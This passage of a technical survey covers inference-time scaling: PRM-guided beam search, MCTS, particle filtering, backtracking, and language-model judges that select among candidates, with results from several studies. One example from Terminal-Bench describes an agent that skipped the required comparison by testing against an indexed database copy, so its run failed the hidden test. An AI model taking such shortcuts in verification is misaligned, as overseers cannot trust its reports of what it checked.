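Snell and colleagues count a search that looks k steps ahead as N × (k + 1) samples, so looking three steps ahead uses four times as many samples as not looking ahead. In the example, if the second step in the table is used as a one-step lookahead, c4 and c6 score 0.90 and c5 scores 0.80. The best three would then include both correct solutions.

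Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), known from programs that play board games, stores all the prefixes in a tree and returns to the promising ones. Each iteration has four parts:

1. Select: start at the question and move down the tree, at each point taking the next step with the highest value of the formula below.
2. Expand: when the path reaches the edge of the tree, sample some new next steps.
3. Roll out: let the generator complete a solution from one of them, and score it.
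4. Back up: add this score to the running average of every prefix on the path.

Chen and colleagues, who compared mathematical and code PRMs, give the usual selection formula:

$$\text{UCT}(s,a)=Q(s,a)+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated value of adding step a to prefix s, N(s) is the number of visits to the prefix, N(s, a) is the number of those visits that took step a, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose the search has visited a prefix 20 times. It took one step 15 times, with an average score of 0.70, and a second step 5 times, with an average of 0.55. With c = 0.5, the values are 0.92 and 0.94, so the search takes the second step next because it has been tried less often, even though its average score is lower.

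MCTS takes a lot of compute because the model has to complete a solution in every iteration. The iterations are also hard to run in parallel, since each one depends on the averages updated in the previous one.

Particle filtering replaces the cut-off in beam search with a random draw. Statisticians developed the method to track a hidden state from noisy observations, and Puri and colleagues adapted it to language models. A "particle" is one of N prefixes.

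1. Let the generator add one step to each of the N prefixes.
2. Score each prefix with the PRM.
3. Draw N prefixes from the pool with replacement, where prefix i has probability $e^{r_i}/\sum_j e^{r_j}$ on each draw. Strong prefixes tend to appear several times and weak ones tend to vanish.
4. Repeat until all the solutions are complete, then return the one with the highest score.

If the software stores the shared text instead of recomputing it, generation takes about as much compute as N complete answers. In the example, at least one of the two correct prefixes survives the first draw 91% of the time, whereas keeping the three highest-scoring prefixes always loses both. The 91% figure depends on how the system turns scores into probabilities. Weighting by the odds r/(1 − r) separates high scores more sharply and lowers it to 83%. Puri and colleagues argue that a PRM is only an approximation,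 and that sampling in proportion to its scores is less sensitive to its errors than searching for the highest score.

### Search compared with best-of-N

Snell and colleagues ran the study that shaped most later work, testing a Google PaLM 2 model on 500 competition mathematics problems. They first tried a PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels, but its errors were easy to exploit, even with best-of-N. They suspected this was because the solutions in that dataset came from GPT-4 and differed from PaLM 2's. They then trained a PRM on PaLM 2's rollouts and used it for all the search experiments, with up to 256 solutions per problem.

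With small compute budgets, beam search was clearly better than best-of-N. With large ones its advantage shrank, and it often did worse. Lookahead search generally did worst for the same amount of computation, although it should have had the most accurate scores. Snell and colleagues attribute this to over-optimisation of the PRM's scores. Some of the solutions that search found ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long.

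They then sorted the problems into five levels by how often the generator solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as its budget grew, but best-of-N did not. On the third and fourth, beam search consistently beat best-of-N. On the hardest, no method made much progress. Their explanation is that the PRM already scores most solutions to easy problems correctly, so more search mainly amplifies any misleading features it has learned to reward. On harder problems, complete correct solutions are rare, and guidance helps the generator reach one.

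Choosing the best method for each difficulty level matched best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation, for example 16 solutions instead of 64. This comparison excludes the samples used to find a problem's difficulty level, which numbered 2,048 even in the version that used PRM scores instead of the answer key.

The 2025 study by Cinquin and colleagues is less favourable to search. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the generator and Qwen's 7B PRM to guide it. The table gives the average accuracy over the 23 problem sets and the total amount of text generated for them.

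| Method | Accuracy | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, last score | 72.7% | 82 million |
| Majority vote over the same eight | 71.4% | 82 million |
| Greedy search, 6 options per step | 71.6% | 56 million |
| Greedy search, 20 options per step | 71.2% | 187 million |
| Beam search, 4 prefixes with 6 options each | 71.8% | 202 million |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 894 million |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 652 million |

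No search method was significantly better than best-of-8, and MCTS generated eleven times as much text. At least one of the eight candidates was correct on 79.8% of problems, so the generator often wrote a correct solution that the PRM did not rank first. Best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring unfinished prefix in the tree, reached a complete solution on only 53% of problems.

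One very bad result lowers the average for MCTS. On a multiple-choice science benchmark, MCTS scored 31.7%, compared with 74.0% for best-of-8. On the other 22 sets, MCTS averages 73.0% and best-of-8 72.6%, which is still a small gain for so much computation.

Cinquin and colleagues attribute the weak results to the PRM's scores for unfinished solutions. The correlation between the PRM's score and a correct final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was also lower on problem sets that the PRM had not been trained on. Beam search uses the scores of unfinished solutions to choose which ones to keep, while best-of-N needs only the scores of complete solutions. MCTS, which in this study averaged only the scores of complete solutions, ranked highest among the search methods.

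Raising the number of options per step from 6 to 20 did not improve greedy search either. The researchers also designed a rule that keeps sampling next steps until the expected improvement in score no longer justifies sampling another. The better version of this rule reached 71.4%, significantly below best-of-8.

Other studies have found large gains. Puri and colleagues compared methods on MATH-500 using the same Qwen PRM and a budget of 64 solutions. DVTS, in the table below, divides the budget among several independent beam searches.

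| Generator | Single answer | Weighted best-of-N | DVTS | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8% | 47.8% | 52.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9% | 59.0% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0% | 82.8% | 83.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6% | 84.6% | 85.4% | 87.0% |

The generator seems to explain much of the disagreement. Particle filtering beat weighted best-of-N by 12 and 15 points with the general-purpose Llama models, but by less than 3 points with Qwen's specialised mathematics models. The last row uses the same generator and PRM that Cinquin and colleagues used. A general model often starts a competition problem badly, and a mathematical PRM can catch this early. A specialised model makes fewer such errors, and the PRM may miss many of those that remain.

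How much search helps also depends on the difficulty of the problems. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Cinquin and colleagues measured accuracies of 16.7% for best-of-8, 26.7% for MCTS and 30.0% for a beam search that ranked prefixes by accumulated score. On AIME 2025, the figures were 13.3%, 23.3% and 16.7%. The search methods solved only one to four more problems than best-of-8, but these results agree with Snell and colleagues' finding that search helps most when problems are hard but still within the model's reach.

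The result can also depend on how a study measures computation. Chen and colleagues report that MCTS was the most accurate method as the number of generations per question grew, followed by beam search, best-of-N and voting. When they limited running time instead, best-of-N led at short limits, and MCTS overtook it only when given more hours. Comparing methods at an equal number of finished solutions can therefore favour search, because it ignores the text that search generates and discards.

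### Scoring unfinished text outside mathematics

For dialogue or summaries, there is usually no PRM, so systems often guide search with an outcome reward model (ORM) trained on complete responses. To test how well this works, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, took pairs of responses where people preferred one, cut both to the same length and checked whether existing ORMs still scored the preferred one higher. The ORMs did so in 57% of pairs at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

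Some of this uncertainty is unavoidable because five words are rarely enough to tell which answer will be better. Training on shortened pairs still helped. To keep the scorer from learning accidental patterns, Xie and colleagues used only pairs where an existing reward model agreed with the final preference, and gave more weight to those where it was confident. With Llama-3-8B as the generator, they ran a beam search that adds a chunk of text at a time. The share of the search's responses that won or tied against an ordinary response rose from 66% to 70%.

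Best-of-64 also reached 70% with the unmodified ORM, and it reached 75% with the new scorer. With the unmodified ORM, the chunk-level search had a higher average reward than best-of-64 (3.67 compared with 3.50) but a lower share of wins and ties. This pattern is the usual sign of over-optimisation, and search seems to have caused more of it than best-of-N did.

### Why the highest-scoring prefix can be a dead end

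Joo and Klabjan (2026) describe the problem mathematically in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*. They call a prefix viable if some continuation reaches the right answer, and a dead end if none does. They model the PRM's score as the true value plus a bias and random noise.

Suppose a viable prefix has a true score two standard deviations of the noise above those of several dead ends. It loses to a single dead end 8% of the time, but with 7 dead ends it loses 29% of the time, and with 31 it loses 52%. The PRM is equally accurate in all three cases, but the winner's curse gets stronger because with more dead ends, noise is more likely to lift at least one of their scores above the viable prefix's.

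Joo and Klabjan prove a general lower bound on the chance that greedy search picks a dead end. For any cut-off λ,

$$P(\text{dead end chosen})\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{N^{\star}}\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Gamma+\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{N^{-}}\right]$$

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. $N^{\star}$ and $N^{-}$ are the numbers of viable prefixes and dead ends, and Γ is the largest advantage that any viable prefix has over any dead end before noise. The first factor is the chance that the noise on every viable prefix stays below λ. The second is the chance that the noise on at least one dead end exceeds Γ + λ. When both happen, a dead end has the top score. The bound is loose. With 7 dead ends in the example above, it guarantees a failure rate of at least 12%, but the actual rate is 29%.

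A weak generator makes both factors worse, because it produces fewer viable prefixes and more dead ends. Sampling more prefixes at each step raises the chance that at least one is viable, but it also adds dead ends. This fits the results of Snell and colleagues' study, where extra search helped little on the hardest problems.

The risk also accumulates. A search that takes a wrong turn at 5% of steps has a 60% chance of still being on a viable path after 10 steps, but only a 21% chance after 30. Keeping w prefixes instead of one helps, because the search then loses every viable path only if w dead ends outscore all the viable prefixes in the same round.

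This theory assumes that the generator can never recover from a wrong step. Reasoning models can notice and correct mistakes, so few of their prefixes are strictly dead ends. The argument about lucky errors still applies to prefixes with a low chance of success, but discarding a good prefix does less harm if the generator can recover from a bad one.

### Keeping different prefixes alive

Errors in a PRM are often shared. If it overrates one way of starting a problem, it probably overrates all the prefixes that start that way, and a beam search then fills up with near-copies of the same mistake. Joo and Klabjan's method, maximin search, therefore penalises similar prefixes. From the N prefixes in a round it keeps the set of m that maximises

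$$\sum_{i\in\text{set}} s_i\;-\;B\sqrt{\sum_{i\in\text{set}}\sum_{j\in\text{set}}K_{ij}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the PRM's score for prefix i, and $K_{ij}$ measures how similar prefixes i and j are, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method computes this similarity from the PRM's hidden states. If similar prefixes have similar errors, the subtracted term is the largest amount by which the PRM could be overrating the whole set. B limits how large those errors can be. The method estimates B from how much the step scores vary within each solution.

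In the word problem, suppose that c1, c2 and c3 start the same way (similarity 1), that c4 and c5 share another start, and that all other pairs have similarity 0. The three highest first-step scores, those of c1, c2 and c3, add up to 2.65. With B = 0.3 the penalty is 0.90, which leaves 1.75. The scores of c1, c3 and c4 add up to 2.60, but the penalty is 0.67, which leaves 1.93. Maximin search would keep this second set, which includes a correct solution that ordinary beam search discards.

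Joo and Klabjan tested the method with two small generators and a PRM of 1.5 billion parameters. On MATH-500, the results were:

| Generator and budget | Best-of-N | Beam search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, N = 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, N = 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, N = 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, N = 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

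Across four benchmarks, maximin search was best or tied for best in 14 of 16 comparisons, and with N = 16 it added less than 1% to the running time. The paper reports average improvements over beam search of 17% to 35%, but these are relative gains, inflated by the AIME results. A rise from 8.9% to 16.7% on AIME, about two problems, counts as an improvement of almost 90%. The gains of 0.6 to 4.4 points on MATH-500 are a fairer summary.

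The researchers also added random noise to the PRM's scores on 100 problems. With a standard deviation of 1, beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4%. Even with a standard deviation of 3, which should leave little of the original ranking, maximin search lost only 5.4%. Much of its benefit therefore seems to come from keeping a varied set of prefixes, whatever their scores.

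Particle filtering needs similar protection. Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, found that Qwen's PRM consistently gave prefixes of 1,000 tokens higher scores than their actual chance of success. When a few of these inflated scores stand out, the random draw copies the same few prefixes over and over, and within some rounds the pool descends from one or two of them. The effective sample size measures this collapse:

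$$\text{ESS}=\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the probability of drawing prefix i. With eight equally likely prefixes, the ESS is 8. If one has probability 0.93 and the others 0.01 each, it is about 1.2, so the system pays for eight prefixes and explores little more than one.

During the first half of the search, their remedy evens out the drawing probabilities whenever the ESS falls to half of N or below, so that more prefixes survive until the scores become informative. An optional addition looks one step ahead and multiplies each prefix's weight by the score of that next step. On 128 problems from MATH-500, with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the generator, best-of-N scored 57.8%, ordinary particle filtering 60.2%, beam search 62.5% and the modified filter 66.4%. With the 7-billion-parameter version, the modified filter solved one more problem than the ordinary one.

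### Going back a step

None of these methods can undo a step once it has discarded the alternatives. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) developed a way to backtrack by erasing the last few steps, with mathematical guarantees. Their goal is to sample from a target distribution, such as the generator's own distribution restricted to correct responses.

If a verifier knew the exact value of every prefix, the system could choose each next step with probability proportional to the generator's probability times the value of the new prefix, and it would never need to go back. Small errors in the verifier's values can make this method drift far from the target distribution. Suppose a generator writes a random string of the letters a, b and c, and a string is correct if it contains no c. In correct strings, a and b should be equally common. If the verifier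 overrates every prefix that ends in a by 10%, the system writes a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This is hard to notice over 100 letters. Over 10,000 letters, the string contains about 5,240 a's instead of 5,000, which is nearly five standard deviations too many, so the system almost never produces a typical correct string.

In another example, the verifier's scores lag one step behind. They are then useless for choosing the next step, but they do show whether the previous one was a mistake. A system can exploit that only if it can go back. The algorithm, VGB, is a random walk on the tree of prefixes:

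1. Start with an empty response.
2. With probability one half, do nothing in this round. The proof needs this pause to guarantee that the walk settles down.
3. Otherwise, give each possible next step a weight equal to the generator's probability for it times the verifier's score for the extended prefix. Give "delete the last step" a weight equal to the score of the current prefix.
4. Choose one of these moves at random, in proportion to the weights.
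5. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds. If the response is then complete, return it. If not, start again.

Suppose the current prefix scores 0.20, but its possible next steps score only 0.05 on average. When the walk moves, it deletes the last step with probability 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05), or 80%. It therefore tends to back out of a prefix that looked promising but has low-scoring next steps.

The verifier's errors also cancel, because a prefix it overrates by 10% gets 10% more weight both on the move into that prefix and on the move that deletes its last step. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if every score is within a constant factor of the true value, and the system can check complete responses exactly, the distribution of returned responses can be made as close to the target as desired, however long the responses are. Without an exact final check the guarantee is weaker, but the errors still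 don't build up with length.

Backtracking makes generation slower. With accurate scores, the weights of the next steps add up to the score of the current prefix, so the walk goes back about as often as it goes forward. For a response of H steps, the basic algorithm needs on the order of H³ moves. A refinement reduces this to H², or roughly 10,000 moves for 100 steps. Sampling complete responses until one passes the check can take far longer, because the number of attempts may grow exponentially with H.

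The experiments are small. Rohatgi and colleagues trained a language model on strings of balanced brackets and asked it to complete unusual ones. With roughly the same number of calls to the generator, no setting of best-of-N or rejection sampling applied block by block was both more accurate and more varied than VGB. In another experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function. Compared with choosing step by step without going back, VGB reduced the error in the distribution of test lengths from 92 to 70, but barely changed the share of distinct outputs (37.4% versus 37.0%).

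Most of these benefits required extra computation, and the tests measured how closely the outputs matched a distribution, not how often a single returned answer was correct. It is still an open question whether this kind of backtracking beats best-of-N on competition mathematics with the same amount of computation.

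## Using language models to judge candidates

A judge receives a prompt containing the problem, one or more candidates and grading instructions. It writes a critique, then gives a score or chooses a candidate. It can work on any task that fits in a prompt, including tasks with no test suite or labelled data.

The judge has to be a capable model. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) prompted 13 models with at most 8 billion parameters to pick the best of four responses. On average, the models succeeded 17% of the time when they rated responses one by one, 20% when they compared them in pairs and 21% when they ranked all four at once, all below the 25% expected from random picks. One model succeeded less than 2% of the time when comparing pairs, so ties and unusable output probably account for part of the shortfall.

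### From single scores to tournaments

Pointwise judging scores each candidate in a separate call to the model. Pairwise judging puts two candidates in each call, and groupwise judging puts several in each call and asks for a score for each candidate. A tournament schedule sets which candidates are judged together. The table gives the number of calls for one full pass over the pool.

| Method | Calls | N = 8 | N = 128 |
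|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool in one call | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Groups of four | N/4 | 2 | 32 |
| Knockout of pairs | N − 1 | 7 | 127 |
| One at a time | N | 8 | 128 |
| Every candidate against three strong ones | at most 4N − 6 | 26 | 506 |
| Every pair | N(N − 1)/2 | 28 | 8,128 |

Judging candidates together can expose a mistake that the judge misses when it sees them separately. Buvanesh and colleagues give an example from a mathematics competition, where the problem was to find the smallest possible value of xyz for positive numbers x, y and z that satisfy three equations. Of 128 candidates from GPT-OSS-20B, 45 gave the correct answer, 1/576, and 67 gave 576 because they assumed that all three numbers were greater than 1. The same model then judged one of the wrong solutions 20 times on its own and 20 times in random groups of four. It gave the solution 10 out of 10 in 19 of the individual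 trials, but only 1 or 2 in 17 of the group trials, where a different answer from another candidate led it to check the assumption.

This benefit requires disagreement within the group, so it is lost when every candidate in the pool has the same wrong answer. About 86% of random groups of four that include this solution also include a candidate with a different answer, which is close to the rate at which the judge caught the error (17 in 20).

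A knockout tournament needs few comparisons, but one wrong judgment can eliminate the correct candidate. Suppose a judge prefers the correct candidate in 78% of pairs, and only one candidate in the pool is correct. With eight candidates, the correct one has to win three rounds, which happens 47% of the time. With 128 candidates, it has to win seven, which happens 18% of the time. Most other schedules therefore compare each candidate with several opponents and average the results.

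Singh and colleagues' $V_1$ pairs candidates as in a Swiss chess tournament. The judge scores both candidates in each pair, and later rounds match candidates whose scores so far are close. This focuses the comparisons on candidates whose order is still unclear.

Buvanesh and colleagues propose a simpler method, SCORPIO, which leaves the groups to chance:

1. Shuffle the N candidates and divide them into groups of K.
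2. In one call per group, have the judge compare the candidates and rate each from 1 to 10.
3. Repeat this M times with a new shuffle each time.
4. Average each candidate's M ratings and return the candidate with the highest average.

The method makes MN/K calls. With 128 candidates (N), groups of four (K) and three repeats (M), it makes 96 calls, compared with 384 for three rounds of pointwise judging.

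### Biases from order and authorship

Judges often give a candidate a higher score because of its place in the prompt. Suppose two candidates deserve scores of 0.62 and 0.66, and the judge adds 0.10 to whichever comes first. If the weaker candidate comes first, it wins by 0.72 to 0.66. Judging the pair in both orders and averaging the scores gives 0.67 and 0.71, so the better candidate wins, but this takes twice as many calls. Shuffling the order at random has the same effect on average if the judging is repeated enough times.

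Position bias is harder to control when one prompt lists many options. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) had models choose among eight answers to each question about a video. On one benchmark, an option's position in the list influenced the weakest judge's choices more than what the video showed.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text from its own model or model family. It matters most when the candidates come from several models, because the judge may then favour some of them unfairly. Changing the order of the candidates or repeating the judgement does not remove this bias, but using a judge from a family that produced none of the candidates does. When one model writes and judges all the candidates, there are no other models' answers to put at a disadvantage, but the judge may still accept its own typical mistakes, as it did with the assumption that x, y and z were greater than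 1.

### A finer score from the same judge

A judge that outputs a whole number from 1 to 5 often gives two candidates the same score. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids most ties by averaging all the possible scores, weighted by the model's probability for each, instead of taking only the most likely one. Suppose a judge gives one candidate a 70% chance of a 5 and a 30% chance of a 4, and gives another a 55% chance of a 5 and a 45% chance of a 4. The most likely score is 5 for both, but the expected scores are 4.70 and 4.55.

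The method also repeats each judgement and asks about separate criteria. With C criteria, M repeats and L score levels, a candidate's score is

$$R(x,y)=\frac{1}{CM}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\ell\cdot P_{c,m}(\ell\mid x,y)$$

where $P_{c,m}(\ell\mid x,y)$ is the probability of score ℓ for criterion c on repeat m. The judge writes a new analysis before each score, so the probabilities differ between repeats. For agents that write code, the three criteria are whether the run met the task's requirements, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure.

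One case from Terminal-Bench V2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, shows the effect of the finer score. The task was to speed up a database query without changing its output. One agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs directly. The other gave up waiting, added indexes to a copy of the database and used the copy for its comparison, and its query failed the benchmark's hidden test. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the pair 100 times:

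| Score | Correct run higher | Tie | Wrong run higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely score, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected score, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The ordinary judge never ranked the wrong run higher, so all its failures were ties. If those ties were broken at random, it would choose correctly about 56% of the time, so the real improvement is from 56% to 77%.

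Across many pairs from the benchmark, the improvements are smaller. Increasing the number of score tokens from one to 20 raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%, and increasing the number of judgements from one to 16 raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%. Each criterion alone gave between 75.2% and 76.4%. All three together gave 78.3%, which still makes the judge an unreliable verifier because it ranks more than one pair in five incorrectly.

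GPT-5.5 does not expose its token probabilities, so Kwok and colleagues had it write the analysis and gave that text to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose probabilities they could read. With one judgement per pair, this method ordered 80.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores.

### The pivot tournament

Kwok and colleagues turn these scores into a choice with a tournament in which every candidate meets a few strong opponents, called pivots.

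1. Arrange the candidates in a random ring and compare each with its neighbour. Every candidate comes first in one prompt and second in another, so a preference for either place cancels on average.
2. Take the q candidates with the best results as pivots.
3. Compare every other candidate with each pivot, and the pivots with each other, skipping pairs that have already met.
4. Return the candidate with the highest average result over all its comparisons.

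For N candidates and q pivots, this needs at most N + q(N − q) + q(q − 1)/2 comparisons. With 20 candidates and three pivots, that is 74 instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair. Only the ring balances the order of the candidates, so an engineer would also have to alternate the order in step 3.

The result of a comparison is a probability instead of a win or a loss. After the scores have been rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, candidate i gets

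$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_i-R_j)}}$$

and candidate j gets the remainder. With this scaling, even the largest possible difference in scores gives only 0.73 to 0.27. A candidate therefore cannot win the tournament through one lopsided result, and the final ranking depends on its average margin over its opponents.

The same judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, selected among runs from newer models on two benchmarks. It used 20 score levels, eight repeats and three criteria, which makes 24 calls per pair.

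| Benchmark | Candidates per task | Average single run | Selected run | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 5 from GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1 each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

Selection closed 38% of the gap between a single run and coverage on the first benchmark and 25% on the second. The gain on Terminal-Bench V2 was about three tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the fairer comparison is with Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the three models alone, which scored 76.8%. Selection beat it by 1.4 points, or seven of the 500 issues. One candidate came from the judge's own model family, so self-preference could have affected some choices.

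In a test with larger pools, Kwok and colleagues drew 20 runs per task on Terminal-Bench V2 with a weaker agent. An average run succeeded 52.6% of the time. $V_1$ raised this to 64.6% with about 20 comparisons per task, and to 65.5% with seven times as many. The pivot tournament scored 66.2% with three pivots and 67.1% with nine, and comparing every pair scored 67.4%. The schedule with the fewest comparisons therefore achieved about four fifths of the gain from comparing every pair, and the remaining difference amounts to two or three tasks.

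### Errors that repetition cannot remove

Repeating a judgement on a pair of candidates helps only if the judge is usually right about that pair. Suppose a judge prefers the incorrect candidate 30% of the time on one pair and 60% of the time on another, and that repeated judgements are independent. Taking the majority of five judgements reduces the error rate on the first pair to 16% but raises it on the second to 68%.

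Buvanesh and colleagues use this difference to divide a judge's errors into two parts. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that wrong candidate i scores at least as high as correct candidate j. The ranking error is the average of $p_{ij}$ over all pairs of one wrong and one correct candidate, and each term splits as

$$p_{ij}=\underbrace{p_{ij}^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})}_{\text{variance}}$$

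The variance is largest when the judge's verdict is a coin toss and vanishes when the verdict is always the same, whether right or wrong. The squared bias vanishes only when the verdict is always right. For the two pairs above, the averages change as follows:

| Judgements | Error on first pair | Error on second pair | Average squared bias | Average variance | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
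| 1 | 30% | 60% | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 16% | 68% | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 25 | 2% | 85% | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.43 |

Using 25 times the computation hardly changes the total error, but it raises the share due to bias from half to 83%. On a real benchmark the total error usually falls, because for a competent judge, pairs like the first outnumber pairs like the second.

SCORPIO averages ratings instead of counting votes, but the same reasoning applies. As M grows, each candidate's average approaches its expected rating. If a wrong candidate has a higher expected rating than the correct one, more repeats make the wrong one more likely to win.

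Buvanesh and colleagues measured both parts with pools of 128 candidates. Two models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, judged their own answers to competition mathematics problems, programming problems and logic puzzles. SCORPIO with groups of four peaked 2 to 7 points higher in accuracy than the better of pointwise judging and $V_1$ on the mathematics problems and logic puzzles. All three methods reached similar peaks on the programming problems.

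Averaged over the six combinations of model and task, the accuracy of the selected answers was still 14.3 points below coverage. Further judging would not have closed this gap. Between 10 and 20 rounds, the variance fell by 19% to 28%, while the squared bias changed by at most 8%. By round 20, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error. The researchers estimate that this share would approach 91% to 99% as computation grows, assuming that the trend in variance continues and bias stays at its last measured level.

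The variance fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. A likely reason is that the pairs still in doubt after many rounds have nearly equal expected ratings, so they take the longest to separate.

Bias and variance also explain some differences between schedules. $V_1$ had more variance than random pairing, probably because close contests are harder to judge consistently, but it had less bias on the programming problems. Groups of eight reduced variance faster than groups of four but increased bias on the programming problems, perhaps because comparing eight programs at once is too difficult. On mathematics with GPT-OSS-20B, SCORPIO's peak was 8 points above the pivot tournament's, but that tournament used only one criterion, so it lacked part of Kwok and colleagues' method.

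As with reward models, a language model judge with a low ranking error can still choose a wrong answer, because overrating a single incorrect candidate can put it at the top of the ranking.

A prompted judge can also score unfinished solutions, which reward-guided search usually does with a trained PRM. In a test with GPT-OSS-20B, Buvanesh and colleagues paused generation every 2,048 tokens, up to four times, and discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of the unfinished solutions. On programming problems, peak accuracy with the judge was 10 points higher than with the better of two alternatives, a trained generative PRM and DeepConf's confidence score. The PRM was at a disadvantage because it had been trained on mathematics. On AIME 2024, DeepConf did about as well as the judge and needed no extra model calls.

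### Different judges and combinations of weak ones

Asking the same judge repeatedly does not remove its bias, so it is more promising to use the computation on a judge that makes different mistakes. When Buvanesh and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B instead of Qwen3.5-4B to judge Qwen3.5-4B's answers, accuracy rose from 67.6% to 75.0% in mathematics and from 57.0% to 71.6% in programming. GPT-OSS-20B is also the more capable model, so the gains may not come only from its making different mistakes.

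As a judge of the programs, Gemma-4-E4B had almost the same squared bias as Qwen3.5-4B, but the two disagreed on 13.9% of pairs. Only Gemma was right on 7.7% of all pairs, and only Qwen on 6.2%. Combining two judges of similar quality can therefore correct some of the errors either would make alone, if the system has a way to identify which one is right.

Weaver (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) combines prompted judges with trained reward models and gives more weight to those it estimates to be more accurate. Measuring accuracy directly would take many labelled answers, so Weaver estimates it largely from how often the judges and reward models agree with each other.

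A simplified case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose three verifiers give right-or-wrong verdicts, make independent errors and do better than chance, with accuracies $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ that are the same for correct and incorrect candidates. If $A_{ij}$ is the share of candidates on which verifiers i and j agree, then

$$2A_{ij}-1=(2a_i-1)(2a_j-1)$$

and therefore

$$(2a_1-1)^2=\frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}$$

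If the first and second verifiers agree on 66% of candidates, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 54%, the right-hand side is 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08 = 0.64. The first verifier's accuracy is then 90%. The same calculation, which uses no labels, gives 70% for the second and 60% for the third.

A simple majority, which weights these three verifiers equally, is right 83% of the time, worse than the first alone. The best weight for each verifier is log[a/(1 − a)], or 2.20, 0.85 and 0.41 here. The first then outweighs the other two together, so the combination is right 90% of the time, the same as the first alone. With more verifiers of similar quality, the weighted combination would beat the best single one.

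If two verifiers misjudge the same kind of answer, they agree more often than independent ones would, so the calculation overestimates their accuracy and gives them too much weight. This could be one reason why, in Iyengar's analysis, Weaver's highest-scoring candidates were very accurate on MATH-500 but less accurate than a single judge's choices on GPQA.

### Is the judge choosing or solving?

A strong judge can do well by solving the problem itself and picking the candidate that matches its answer. In that case, asking the judge for its own answer would take less compute than sampling a pool of candidates. *Selecting or Solving?* tests for this by running each judge with and without the candidates. The benefit of selection is the increase in accuracy when the judge sees them.

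Qwen3.5-27B generated eight candidate answers to each of 1,837 difficult questions about videos. A majority vote scored 58.9%, and coverage was 78.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.1% by itself and 62.0% when choosing from the candidates, more than the vote. The much weaker Phi-3.5-V improved more, from 32.5% to 51.8%, but remained 7 points below the vote. A judge that is poor at solving the questions can therefore improve a lot when given candidates and still not be worth using.

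On an easier benchmark, another strong model, Muse Spark 1.1, chose the correct candidate 87.2% of the time, while voting scored 79.2%. The model scored about a point higher when it answered the questions without seeing the candidates, so the eight-point lead over voting came from using a better model, and selection contributed nothing. On a third benchmark, where voting scored 91.0%, using the same judge lowered accuracy to 87.8%.

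The test without candidates takes one extra call per question and would be useful in any study where the judge is stronger than the generator. It is less important in Kwok and colleagues' experiments, where an older, cheaper model judged newer models' answers.

### Choosing among agent runs

When an agent repairs software or operates a computer, two successful runs may have no text in common, so a program cannot count matching answers. A run can also fill hundreds of pages with commands and their output, so a judge must either find the few lines that matter or be given better evidence than the log.

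*CodeMonkeys* supplies such evidence by having the model write tests. Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *CodeMonkeys*, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to produce ten candidate edits for each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The model wrote a test script alongside each edit and revised both, aiming for a test that fails on the original code and passes on the edited code. Selection then has three stages:

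1. Run all ten tests on all ten edits and keep the three edits that pass the most tests. Shorter edits win ties.
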